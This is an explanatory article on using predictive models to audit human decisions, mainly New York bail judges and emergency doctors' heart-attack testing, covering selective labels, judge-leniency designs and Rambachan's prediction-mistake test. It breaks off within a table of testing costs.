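# When Machine Learning Audits Human Judges, Doctors and Hiring Managers

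## How a predictive model can check a human decision

An audit of human decisions compares what people decided with what a statistical model predicts about the same cases, and with what happened afterwards if that is known, to find mistakes, inconsistency or bias. Since about 2017, economists and computer scientists have used machine learning to audit judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, doctors who decide whom to test for a disease, and recruiters who decide whom to interview. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over the underlying question of whether a formula can match an expert's judgment.

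### The forecast inside the decision

An arrested person in the United States normally goes before a judge within a day or two. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, require cash bail, or refuse release. The defendant's guilt is decided at a later stage. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the judge should consider public safety and the chance that the defendant will skip court. The decision therefore involves predicting pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest while the defendant is free awaiting trial.

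A doctor who orders a scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung is making a prediction, since the scan is worth its cost only if there is a fair chance of finding a clot. A recruiter reading a résumé is predicting how the applicant would do in an interview or on the job.

A predictive model makes the forecast explicit. Researchers collect past cases and record the outcome of each, along with the facts on file when the person decided, such as age, charge and prior record. A training procedure searches through many possible formulas for turning those facts into a probability and keeps the one with the smallest errors, using a measure the researchers have chosen. A flexible enough formula can memorise patterns that don't hold beyond the past cases, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, if all three left-handed burglars in the file skipped court, the formula may pick up that pattern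 even though it doesn't help predict what the next left-handed burglar will do. To guard against this, statisticians train the formula on one part of the data and judge it only by its performance on the rest, called the held-out cases.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a model's performance when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right more than 95% of the time but helps nobody. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which is useful but far from perfect. A model should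 also be calibrated, meaning that about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend.

Those six tools are risk assessments that courts give judges, mostly simple formulas that add up points. An auditor usually trains a more flexible model, and judges don't need to see its output.

### Wrong ranking, noise and bias

Human decisions can go wrong in several ways, and evidence of one kind of error is not evidence of another. One kind is wrong ranking, which means releasing people at high risk while jailing others at low risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe an early direct test of it. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between the judges' forecasts and the defendants' records was about 0.2. That is a poor result, even allowing for how much happens to a person in twenty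 years that no judge could foresee.

Noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases. One judge may be tougher than another overall, or tougher on drug charges but softer on burglary. The same judge's decisions can also vary over time. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study that found sentences in Louisiana rose by about 6% after upset losses by the state university's football team, and by more when the judge was an alumnus, although the losses had no bearing on how dangerous the defendants were.

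Bias against a group is error that consistently goes in one direction, as when a judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard than white defendants of the same risk. Averaging over many decisions tends to cancel out noise, but it does not remove bias.

Suppose two judges both rank defendants perfectly by risk, but one jails the riskiest 10 percent and the other jails the riskiest 35 percent. Whether a defendant between those cutoffs goes to jail depends on which judge hears the case. It is not clear that either judge is mistaken. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat such differences in leniency as a preference between two errors, jailing the harmless and freeing the dangerous, and data on risk cannot settle which preference is right. A gap in release rates between racial groups also does not establish bias by itself, and equal rates do not rule it out, because the groups may differ in average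 risk.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared human judgment with simple formulas. He concluded that the formulas led to better decisions. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) describe the reviews that followed in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. In the largest review they describe, which covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology, formulas typically matched or beat people.

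More surprisingly, a formula can predict outcomes better than the people it imitates, even when it is fitted only to their judgments and not to any outcomes. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, fitted a formula to a graduate admissions committee's judgments of 111 applicants, using four facts from each applicant's file. He then compared both the committee's judgments and the formula's with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. The formula's correlation with those ratings was 0.06 higher than the committee's.

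How can a copy beat the original? Kaufmann and Wittmann use an identity from psychology known as the lens model equation. Fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the facts on file, and a second that predicts the expert's judgments from the same facts. The expert's accuracy *r*, the correlation between judgment and outcome, then splits into two parts:

*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

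*Rₑ* measures how well the facts predict the outcome, *Rₛ* measures how closely the expert follows his own formula, and *G* measures how closely the two formulas agree. *C* captures whatever the expert gets right for reasons that neither formula contains. The imitation's accuracy is *G* · *Rₑ*. This leaves out the second term and the factor *Rₛ*, which is below 1 for any expert who is not perfectly consistent.

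Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 0.9, *Rₑ* is 0.6 and *Rₛ* is 0.8. If the expert has no special insight, so that *C* is zero, his accuracy is 0.43 and the imitation's is 0.54. The imitation is more accurate because it applies the expert's policy more consistently than he does. But if *C* is 0.3, the expert's accuracy rises to 0.58, higher than the imitation's. So the result depends on whether what the imitation leaves out of the expert's judgment is mostly noise or mostly knowledge.

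When people's judgments differ from a formula built to imitate them, the difference has on average been mostly noise. Kaufmann and Wittmann found in a meta-analysis that such formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated, and that the advantage was larger when the outcome was an objective fact than when it was a test score or somebody's opinion. They found no clear sign that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judge was a novice or an expert. But the individual results are modest and varied. Nine nuclear medicine physicians estimating the chance of coronary disease did worse than their formulas by 0.07, while six polygraph interpreters did better than theirs by 0.06.

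*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a published rule assessed the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. Doctors and the rule missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons, though the rule raised fewer false alarms in nine of those. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than doctors did in any comparison.

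Most of the differences seemed to come from the doctors and the rules using different thresholds. One study compared doctors' estimates with a checklist in about 8,100 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung. Of the patients the checklist cleared, 1.3% had a clot, against 3.0% of those the doctors cleared. But the checklist cleared only 24% of patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. Doctors told to be equally cautious might have missed as few clots. Two features of the review weaken it as evidence against Meehl. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. And in 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had more help than they would get on an ordinary shift, because they worked with structured data collection, which may have prompted them to gather the facts that the rule uses.

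Many people assume that risk tools predict offending better than unaided judgment does. Viljoen, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, and her co-authors thought it unclear how good the evidence was, so they reviewed the existing reviews, of which they found nine. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that compared the two directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, the tools' total scores predicted violent offending, and offending of any kind, significantly better than people did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe the comparisons with human judgment in criminal justice as mixed. In one well-known experiment, lay people recruited online roughly matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Unlike judges, they learned after each case whether they had been right. Participants in experiments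 without that feedback did considerably worse.

On average, formulas do better than people, by a margin that depends on the task and on how the researchers set up the comparison. This average doesn't show whether a particular judge is making mistakes, so an auditor has to examine the records to find out.

### What the records leave out

Many of the older studies gave the expert and the formula the same paper profile, but a judge in court also sees the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this difference in symbols. The model's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of the recorded facts alone. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is her private information, the informative things she can see but nobody recorded, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. The last term, *ε*, stands for distractions such as fatigue or an irrelevant mannerism. From outside, *U* and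 *ε* look alike, because both show up as decisions that the file does not explain.

Private information is a bigger problem because auditors do not know how every case turned out. A detained defendant has no chance to miss court, an untested patient has no test result, and a rejected applicant never does the job. Outcomes are recorded only for the people the decision-maker selected, who are not a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of the same name.

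The following table uses invented data to show how a judge who detains exactly the right people can look incompetent. For each of 100 defendants, the file records only whether the criminal record is short or long. The second column shows information visible only in the courtroom.

| Record on file | What the judge sees in court | Defendants | Decision | Would commit misconduct if released | Outcome in the data |
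|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Nothing notable | 40 | Released | 8 (20%) | 8 of 40 |
| Long | Family present, steady job | 40 | Released | 4 (10%) | 4 of 40 |
| Long | Threatens a witness | 20 | Detained | 16 (80%) | None |

The judge has jailed the 20 most dangerous people. Among released defendants, the misconduct rate is 10% for those with a long record and 20% for those with a short record, so a model trained on these data rates the long-record group as safer. An auditor who has only the file would conclude that the judge made a mistake by jailing 20 people from the safer group and nobody from the riskier one.

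The auditor might propose freeing the 20 detainees and jailing 20 of the short-record defendants instead. By the model's estimates, this would reduce misconduct from 12 cases to 10 without changing the jail population. In fact, the swap would prevent about 4 cases and add 16, doubling the total to 24.

The mistake was to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same file. That assumption would have been sound if the judge had acted only on the file and on noise. Selective labels cause this error when the judge also acts on private information.

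An auditor can check a model where it is stricter than the human, but has to guess where it is more generous. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record. Without further assumptions, the auditor should report a range. In the invented court, the swap would lead to between 8 cases of misconduct, if all 20 freed detainees behaved, and 28, if none did. That range includes both the true figure of 24 and the current total of 12, so the data don't show whether the swap would increase or reduce misconduct.

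Even with complete data, a remaining obstacle is that a decision-maker may have aims other than the outcome the model predicts. A sentencing judge weighs remorse, culpability and what the offender deserves as well as the risk of another crime, so an audit based only on predicted reoffending can count deserved severity or mercy as an error. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this omitted payoff bias. This is why so many audits study bail, where the law limits judges to a few concerns, and why careful auditors check whether decisions that look wrong when measured by missed court dates also look wrong when measured by violent crime.

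Even a narrow aim may be badly measured. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) gives the example of people who behave identically but face different odds of arrest because they live in different neighbourhoods. A model trained on arrests will learn the effect of neighbourhood as well as behaviour.

### Help from the rota

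In many courts, defendants go before whichever judge is on duty. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, meaning that cases reach decision-makers by rota or chance, so each decision-maker sees similar cases on average. Some judges are more lenient than others and release some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, so researchers can observe how those defendants behave when free.

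Suppose the invented court has a second judge, who sees 100 similar defendants and detains only 5 of the 20 who threatened a witness. The other 15 go free, and 12 of them commit misconduct. This judge's data contain 55 released defendants with long records, of whom 16 (29%) committed misconduct. The rate for those with short records is still 20%, so a long record no longer falsely appears to mean low risk.

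Auditors can also compare a judge with a model without guessing any outcomes. The lenient judge released 95 people, which led to 24 cases of misconduct. The model chooses 15 of them to detain, bringing the total detained to 20, the same as the strict judge's. Since all 15 were in fact released, their outcomes are on file and the auditor can subtract any misconduct they committed. The model knows only that people with long records are riskier, so it picks 15 of the 55 who have them and prevents about 4 cases, leaving 20. The strict judge detained the same number of people and had only 12 cases, so the test correctly favours her over the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that with real bail data, including the well-known study of New York City, this kind of exercise favours the algorithm.

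The method fails if clerks steer difficult cases to particular judges. It also gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers test a range of assumptions about them. The simulated policy also includes the lenient judge's own detentions, five in the example, so if the model does better, that judge's skill may be part of the reason.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also use this variation to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and of Black defendants, including those detained. A fair comparison of release rates requires these estimates. Companies seldom assign résumés with research in mind, but Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent screeners create similar variation by accident. If a recruiter's choices are noisy enough, some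 applicants of the kind she usually rejects get through, and a model can learn how they perform. If she is biased and perfectly consistent, the model can learn only her bias and will reproduce it.

American courts adopted risk tools on the understanding that judges would make the final decision, and legal duties of human oversight extend the same arrangement to other automated decisions. This human final check, in which a person must approve or may reverse an automated recommendation before it takes effect, assumes that the person will catch what the machine missed or, in the notation above, that *U* outweighs *ε*. An audit tests that assumption by using a model to check the person's decisions. If a judge overrules a recommendation because the defendant has just threatened a witness, a sound audit should find that her decision led to fewer crimes. It should also detect when she overrules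 recommendations for irrelevant reasons, such as her football team's loss on Saturday.

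## Past bail decisions compared with predicted risk

The best-known audit of judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), covers 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide where the defendant would wait for trial. It counts only whether the defendant ended up free or in jail. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a later reanalysis of the same records, reports that 73.6% of defendants went free. The rest spent about two months in jail on average.

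New York suits an audit because its unusually narrow law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, not the risk of a new crime. The main model therefore predicts missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call a missed court date a "crime" for short, so their headline figures about crime in New York refer to missed court dates.

The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has missed court before and whether the charge is a felony, and assigns a risk to each group. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds many in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the model on cases that were not used to build it. Its inputs were facts that the judge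 also had, such as the prior record and the current charge, and they excluded race.

The model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, 62.7% were arrested for other crimes, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. By comparison, about 15% of all released defendants in Rambachan and Ludwig's sample missed court. If judges had used private information to release the safer half of the riskiest group, the people they released should have missed court much less often than the model predicted. The rate was only a little lower, as it would be if judges could spot some of the safer people.

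This does not yet show that the judges misjudged the risk. A judge who believes jail does great harm might release people knowing that more than half of them will miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues had no record of what the judges believed, so they compared the decisions of lenient and stricter judges.

### Whom strict judges add to the jail

Suppose all judges rank defendants correctly by risk and differ only in how much risk they tolerate. A strict judge would then jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the defendants the lenient judge would release.

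New York's judges hear cases according to who is on shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency and checked that, within the same courthouse, day of the week and year, the recorded facts about defendants were unrelated to the judge's leniency. They then looked at the additional defendants jailed by the second most lenient group compared with the most lenient. Jailing the 12.0% of defendants with the highest predicted risk would have accounted for all these extra detentions, but only 33.2% of the extra detainees had predicted risk that high. The same pattern appeared among the stricter groups.

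To measure the harm from this, the researchers began with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. They simulated jailing these people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and subtracted the court dates each had actually missed. The simulation avoids the selective labels problem because all of these defendants had been released.

Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group did, and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points, about half as much. With the full 13.0 points, it would have reduced missed dates by 32.9%.

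The simulated policy keeps the lenient judges' own detentions, but Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that those judges' skill explained the result.

### Re-ranking every defendant

A court that adopted the model's ranking would also release people who are now in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated this larger change. In the published version of the study, ranking all defendants by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

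These figures made the study famous, but they are less well supported than the comparison of strict and lenient judges. The simulation requires an outcome for every jailed defendant whom the model would release, and no such outcomes exist. The researchers imputed them by assuming that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with a similar file. They split the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to supply the imputed outcomes and one to test the policy, so that errors shared by the model and the imputation could not inflate the results.

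Splitting the data does not correct for private information. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), which covers the same kind of bail decision, warns that estimates ignoring such information may be "badly biased".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model jails 100 people whom judges released, 50 of whom are known to have missed court, and releases 100 whom judges jailed. Released people with files similar to those of the jailed group miss court 10% of the time, so we would predict 10 missed dates among the newly released, a net reduction of 40. If the jailed group is really three times as risky as its files suggest, the reduction falls to 20, and at five times it disappears. So when the two groups differ widely in risk on file, the model can still reduce missed court dates even if judges had a good deal of information that the files lack.

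Kleinberg and colleagues ran such checks. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the method, the researchers used differences in judges' leniency to estimate how jailed defendants would behave if released, and tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. The gains remained qualitatively similar even under fairly extreme assumptions. It would still be reckless to read 24.7% as a forecast.

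Kleinberg and colleagues use the figure to indicate scale, not to propose that software decide. The simulation assumes that the court follows the ranking in every case. Judges may ignore a risk score, so researchers need a field trial, such as one in Wisconsin, to find out how judges respond to it.

The ranking might also reduce missed court dates at the expense of something else judges care about, such as violence, which a judge might weigh more heavily than the law allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained only on missed court dates reduced every category of crime, including the most serious, because people at high risk of one kind of misconduct tend to be at high risk of the others. A model trained on murder, rape and robbery could reduce those crimes by more than half with no increase in detention.

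Judges might also care about racial equity. The model doesn't use race, but prior record can be correlated with race, so a ranking by risk could in principle jail more Black and Hispanic defendants. In the simulations, a suitably designed rule reduced missed court dates, the jail population and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time. Because this result only compares jail populations, it doesn't show whether judges hold Black and white defendants of equal risk to different standards, which Arnold and colleagues studied in the same courts.

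Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern outside New York when they repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of those courts also consider public safety, so the model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges again released people with very high predicted risk, and the simulated gains were again large.

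### The judges' own habits, applied consistently

To investigate why judges rank defendants badly, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using the same facts but no information about what the defendant did afterwards. They then used its predictions to build a rule that releases defendants, starting with those judges are most likely to release, until it reaches the desired release rate.

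This "predicted judge" is the same kind of imitation that Dawes built from an admissions committee's ratings. It did much better than the judges themselves. If judges had departed from their usual pattern mainly because of useful private information, it should have done worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges are mostly noise. This finding is about their net effect, so judges may still have useful private information in some cases, as long as noise does more harm in others.

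Part of the imitation model's advantage may come from averaging the habits of many judges, which removes disagreements between judges as well as each judge's inconsistency. Two judges could each be perfectly consistent, one too harsh on drug charges and the other too lenient, and the average of the two would still beat both. The result shows that departures from the common pattern did not improve decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is inconsistency within individual judges.

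### Whether any aims could excuse the judge

The New York study treats judges as a group. To infer mistakes from it, a reader has to assume that all judges have the same aims, that those aims don't depend on who the defendant is, and that every judge has private information of the same quality (Rambachan 2022, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*). None of these assumptions is very plausible, since one judge may be more lenient with teenagers and another may be better at reading faces.

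Rambachan therefore examines judges one at a time. He asks whether a judge with accurate beliefs about risk could have made the same decisions, given any possible aims and private information. If not, he calls the judge's behaviour a systematic prediction mistake.

The reasoning starts from a single choice. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will miss court, given everything the judge knows. Let *a* be the cost, in her eyes, of releasing someone who then misses court, and *b* the cost of jailing someone who would have appeared. Release has an expected cost of *p* · *a* and jail has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *b*. She should release the defendant when the first amount is smaller, which means when

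*p* < *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The right-hand side is her threshold. If she considers a missed court date three times as bad as a needless detention, her threshold is 25%. The auditor doesn't need to know *a* or *b*.

Everyone she releases has a risk at or below the threshold, so the average risk of any group of people she releases is also at or below it. Everyone she jails is at or above it, and so is the average of any group she jails. This remains true whatever she saw in the courtroom, provided that her beliefs are accurate on average. Now sort the defendants into bands according to the risk that a model predicts from their files. The misconduct rate among those she released, in every band, must be no higher than the rate among those she jailed, in any band:

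highest *R*ⱼ over all bands *j* ≤ lowest *D*ₖ over all bands *k*

*R*ⱼ is the observed rate among the people she released in band *j*. *D*ₖ is an upper bound on the rate among the people she jailed in band *k*, since nobody can observe that rate.

The threshold may differ between groups that the judge wants to treat differently. If she is more lenient towards the young, the auditor applies the inequality to young and older defendants separately. But the auditor has to limit which traits can justify a separate threshold. If every recorded fact could affect the judge's aims, she could have a different threshold for every type of defendant, and no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake. The auditor also needs the bound, because without it one could always suppose that everyone the judge jailed would have missed court and that she somehow knew.

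### A bound from a lenient judge

The bound comes from judges who release more people. The invented numbers below are for two judges who each see 100 defendants from a low-risk band.

| Defendants in the low-risk band | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 95 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 10 | 5 |
| Detained | 5 | 30 |

Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 10 missed court. Even if all 5 defendants that judge jailed would also have missed court, the total would be only 15. Cases reach the two judges by rota, so the same limit applies to the strict judge's 100 defendants, apart from sampling error. Five of the defendants she released missed court, so at most 10 of the 30 she jailed (33%) would have done so.

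Suppose the strict judge released 40 people in a high-risk band and 18 of them, or 45%, missed court. That is above 33%, so she fails the test. If her threshold was 40%, she should not have released a group that misses court 45% of the time, and if it was 50%, she should not have jailed a group that would miss court at most 33% of the time. No threshold fits both decisions, and nothing she knew privately about individual defendants can change these averages.

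If only 12 of the 40 had missed court, the rate would be 30% and she would pass the test. Passing is only weak evidence of skill, because the true rate among the people a judge jailed could be well below the bound. The lenient judge is even harder to fault, because all 5 of the people she jailed in the low-risk band might have missed court, so her bound for that band is 100%. Failing the test is still fairly strong evidence that something is wrong.

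The calculation requires only that the two judges see similar defendants. Their aims and powers of observation can be completely different. Many other studies that use judges' leniency rely on a stronger assumption, that the strict judge would jail everyone the lenient one would jail.

### Twenty-five New York judges

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the New York data, each with at least 5,000. They left out defendants recorded as neither Black nor white, judges with few cases, and court shifts with too few cases or only one judge. Roughly 569,000 cases remained, and the 25 judges handled 243,118 of them.

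The researchers trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort defendants into ten risk bands. They could not feasibly compare every combination of recorded facts, because even yes-or-no versions of those facts define 134,062 types of defendant, with about four cases each. The model's AUC was 0.69, in the same range as the courtroom tools in the review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. For the bounds, the researchers grouped judges into fifths by leniency.

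Twelve of the 25 judges (48%) failed the test when it allowed race and age to affect their aims. A test with a 5% error rate will fail some faultless judges by chance if it runs 25 times. After a correction for this, five judges (20%) still failed. The table gives the corrected share of judges who failed under different assumptions. In each column, the judge may apply different thresholds to different groups.

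| Outcome the judge wants to avoid | Same threshold for all | By race | By race and age | By race and felony charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 24% | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Missed court date, with the choice to set bail as the decision | 32% | 32% | 32% | 52% |
| Missed court date or rearrest, as one outcome | 76% | 72% | 64% | 92% |
| Missed court date, non-violent arrest and violent arrest, as separate outcomes | 24% | 24% | 20% | 32% |

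Judges should fail the test less often when they are allowed more freedom to treat groups differently, yet the failure rate rises when they may take felony charges into account. This is probably because the researchers rebuilt the prediction model and the risk bands for each set of groups, so the columns differ in more than that one assumption.

Another version of the test replaced the lenient-judge bounds with a cruder ceiling, which let jailed defendants be several times as risky as released defendants in the same band, and up to ten times in the loosest case. A large share of judges still failed across a range of these ceilings, so the result does not depend entirely on how the rota assigned cases to judges.

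The judges who failed mostly underreacted to risk, behaving as if high-risk and low-risk defendants were more alike than they are. Rambachan measures this with odds. In one of his examples, one type of defendant has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance, so the odds are 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16. A judge who believes the chances are 67% and 33% is assuming odds of 2 and 1/2, a ratio of 4. Dividing 4 by 16 gives 0.25, and any value below 1 indicates underreaction. Some of the New York estimates were too imprecise to be informative, but the rest were all below 1.

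Underreaction should cause the largest errors among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and it did. For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. The largest violation involved Black defendants for 75% of the failing judges when thresholds could vary by race and age, and for 93% when they could vary by race and felony charge.

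Rambachan simulated a policy in which a model replaces the judges who failed, but only for cases in the four extreme risk bands. Those judges still decide the rest. He scored each policy by the harm from missed court dates and detention, using the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. The partial replacement did at least as well as the judges under every weighting of the two harms, and up to 20% better under some.

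Replacing the same judges with an algorithm in all their cases improved outcomes under most weightings of the two errors. But when a needless detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 of a missed court date, it brought no improvement or made outcomes worse. Automating the decisions of judges who had passed the test could also do harm. Rambachan suggests that in the middle bands of predicted risk, judges may know something useful that isn't in the file. If he is right, a human check is least valuable when the file indicates very high or very low risk, and overrides in those cases deserve the most suspicion.

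### Objections to the New York evidence

The main New York results test the model's predictions against court attendance, which courts record without relying on police, so the objection that arrests measure policing as well as behaviour has limited force against them. Past arrests do still enter the model as inputs. Missed court dates are also a flawed measure, because a person who forgets a hearing counts the same as one who flees the state.

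The objection is stronger against results that use rearrest, including the national replication and the finding that at least 64% of judges fail when rearrest counts. The 64% figure is also weaker because New York law required judges to ignore the risk of new crimes. A judge who obeyed would rank defendants by their chance of missing court, so she could fail a test that assumes she also wants to prevent rearrest, even if all her predictions were accurate. The 20% figure is safer to cite.

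A more serious problem arises when a judge has aims that the test rules out. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that they are testing two claims at once, that the judge predicts accurately and that her aims depend only on the listed traits, so a failure could mean that either is false. Their example is family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but the data do not record. A defendant who looks after small children alone may be more likely to miss a hearing, but jailing her would also do more harm, so a judge might knowingly release her despite the risk. With enough such cases, a judge who predicts accurately would fail the test.

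An unrecorded circumstance could explain the results only if it raised both the risk and the harm of jailing the defendant, or lowered both. The test already allows for circumstances that affect only the risk, which are ordinary private information. The law makes this explanation a little less plausible, because it gave judges few legitimate grounds for pursuing other aims. But a judge who pursues an aim the law doesn't recognise is not making a prediction mistake, and a better risk score would not change her mind.

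Judges may also not have been assigned entirely at random. Rambachan checked whether recorded facts about defendants could predict how lenient their judge was, and they could not, except among young Black defendants. With about a dozen such checks, one failure could easily be chance, and the differences were tiny. Judges also fail the paper's test of their decisions when defendants are grouped by race and felony charge, and the assignment checks found no problem in those groups.

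All the New York findings come from one set of records, so Rambachan and Ludwig's analysis is a stricter examination of the same courts, not an independent replication. The cases also predate 2019, when the state changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their results hold under the new rules. Where a judge can no longer set bail, she can't jail a low-risk defendant by setting an amount he can't pay. Mistakes in the lowest risk bands may therefore have become rarer, but the reform gives no similar reason to expect fewer mistakes in the highest bands.

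## Past medical decisions compared with patients' outcomes

A bail auditor never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Medical auditors are missing less information, because an untested patient who was having a heart attack may come back in worse condition or die, and his records usually include this. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such outcomes to audit emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack.

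Mullainathan and Obermeyer use "heart attack" to mean a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux can also cause. To find a blockage for certain, a cardiologist performs a catheterization, which involves threading an instrument into the arteries, injecting dye and taking X-rays. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. Catheterization costs about $28,000, by the estimates in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 appendix, and occasionally causes a stroke. Some patients first have a stress test, which costs about $4,000 and monitors the heart during exercise, but they still need catheterization if the result is positive. The audit counts either procedure as a test.

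The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to the emergency department of a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers left out people aged 80 or over and people with conditions such as advanced cancer or dementia, who often cannot benefit from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of visits. The researchers count a test as positive if it led to a stent or bypass surgery, and 14.6% of the tests did.

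The model combines boosted trees, the method used in the New York bail study, with LASSO, which builds a linear formula and drops most of the candidate variables. It uses more than 16,000 facts that were on file when the patient reached the triage desk. The model was trained on two thirds of the data according to the paper's introduction, but three quarters according to its methods section. The second figure fits the size of the held-out sample.

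Mullainathan and Obermeyer use the model only to find groups of patients whose doctors may have made mistakes, and then check what happened to those patients. They do not count a doctor's disagreement with the model as a mistake in itself. If doctors tested a group that the model rates as low-risk, the test results show whether the tests were worthwhile. If doctors left a high-risk group untested, the patients' later health shows whether the risk was real. With a poor model, the researchers might therefore miss some mistakes, but they could not easily find false ones.

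### Incentives and misjudged risk

American health policy has long assumed that doctors test too much because they earn money from tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's framework separates this explanation from bad judgment. Suppose for simplicity that tests are never wrong. Let *b* be the patient's chance of having a blockage, *c* the cost of the test, *s* the cost of treatment and *τ* the value of treating a blockage. The test is worth doing when

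*b* > *c* / (*τ* − *s*)

A doctor acts on her own estimate of the risk, *h*, and may gain an amount *ν* from each test, such as a fee. She orders the test when

*h* > (*c* − *ν*) / (*τ* − *s*)

If a doctor estimates patients' risk accurately, a fee for testing only lowers the level of risk at which she orders a test. She will test some patients who don't need it, but she will never miss one who does. Doctors who both test patients who don't need it and miss patients who do must be misjudging the risk.

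### Tests with little chance of finding anything

A test can be the right decision even if the result is negative. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, on youcanknowthings, an emergency doctor explains that she first tries to rule out conditions that could kill the patient, even when something harmless is more likely. To judge a test fairly, auditors therefore have to ask whether the chance of finding a blockage was high enough to justify the cost.

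Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated how many years of life each patient would lose to a heart attack and assumed, based on clinical trials, that treatment prevents a quarter of that loss. On average, testing cost $89,714 per life-year gained, well below the common limit of $150,000. The table splits the held-out tests into fifths by predicted risk. The last column covers everyone in the same range of risk, including patients doctors did not test.

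| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

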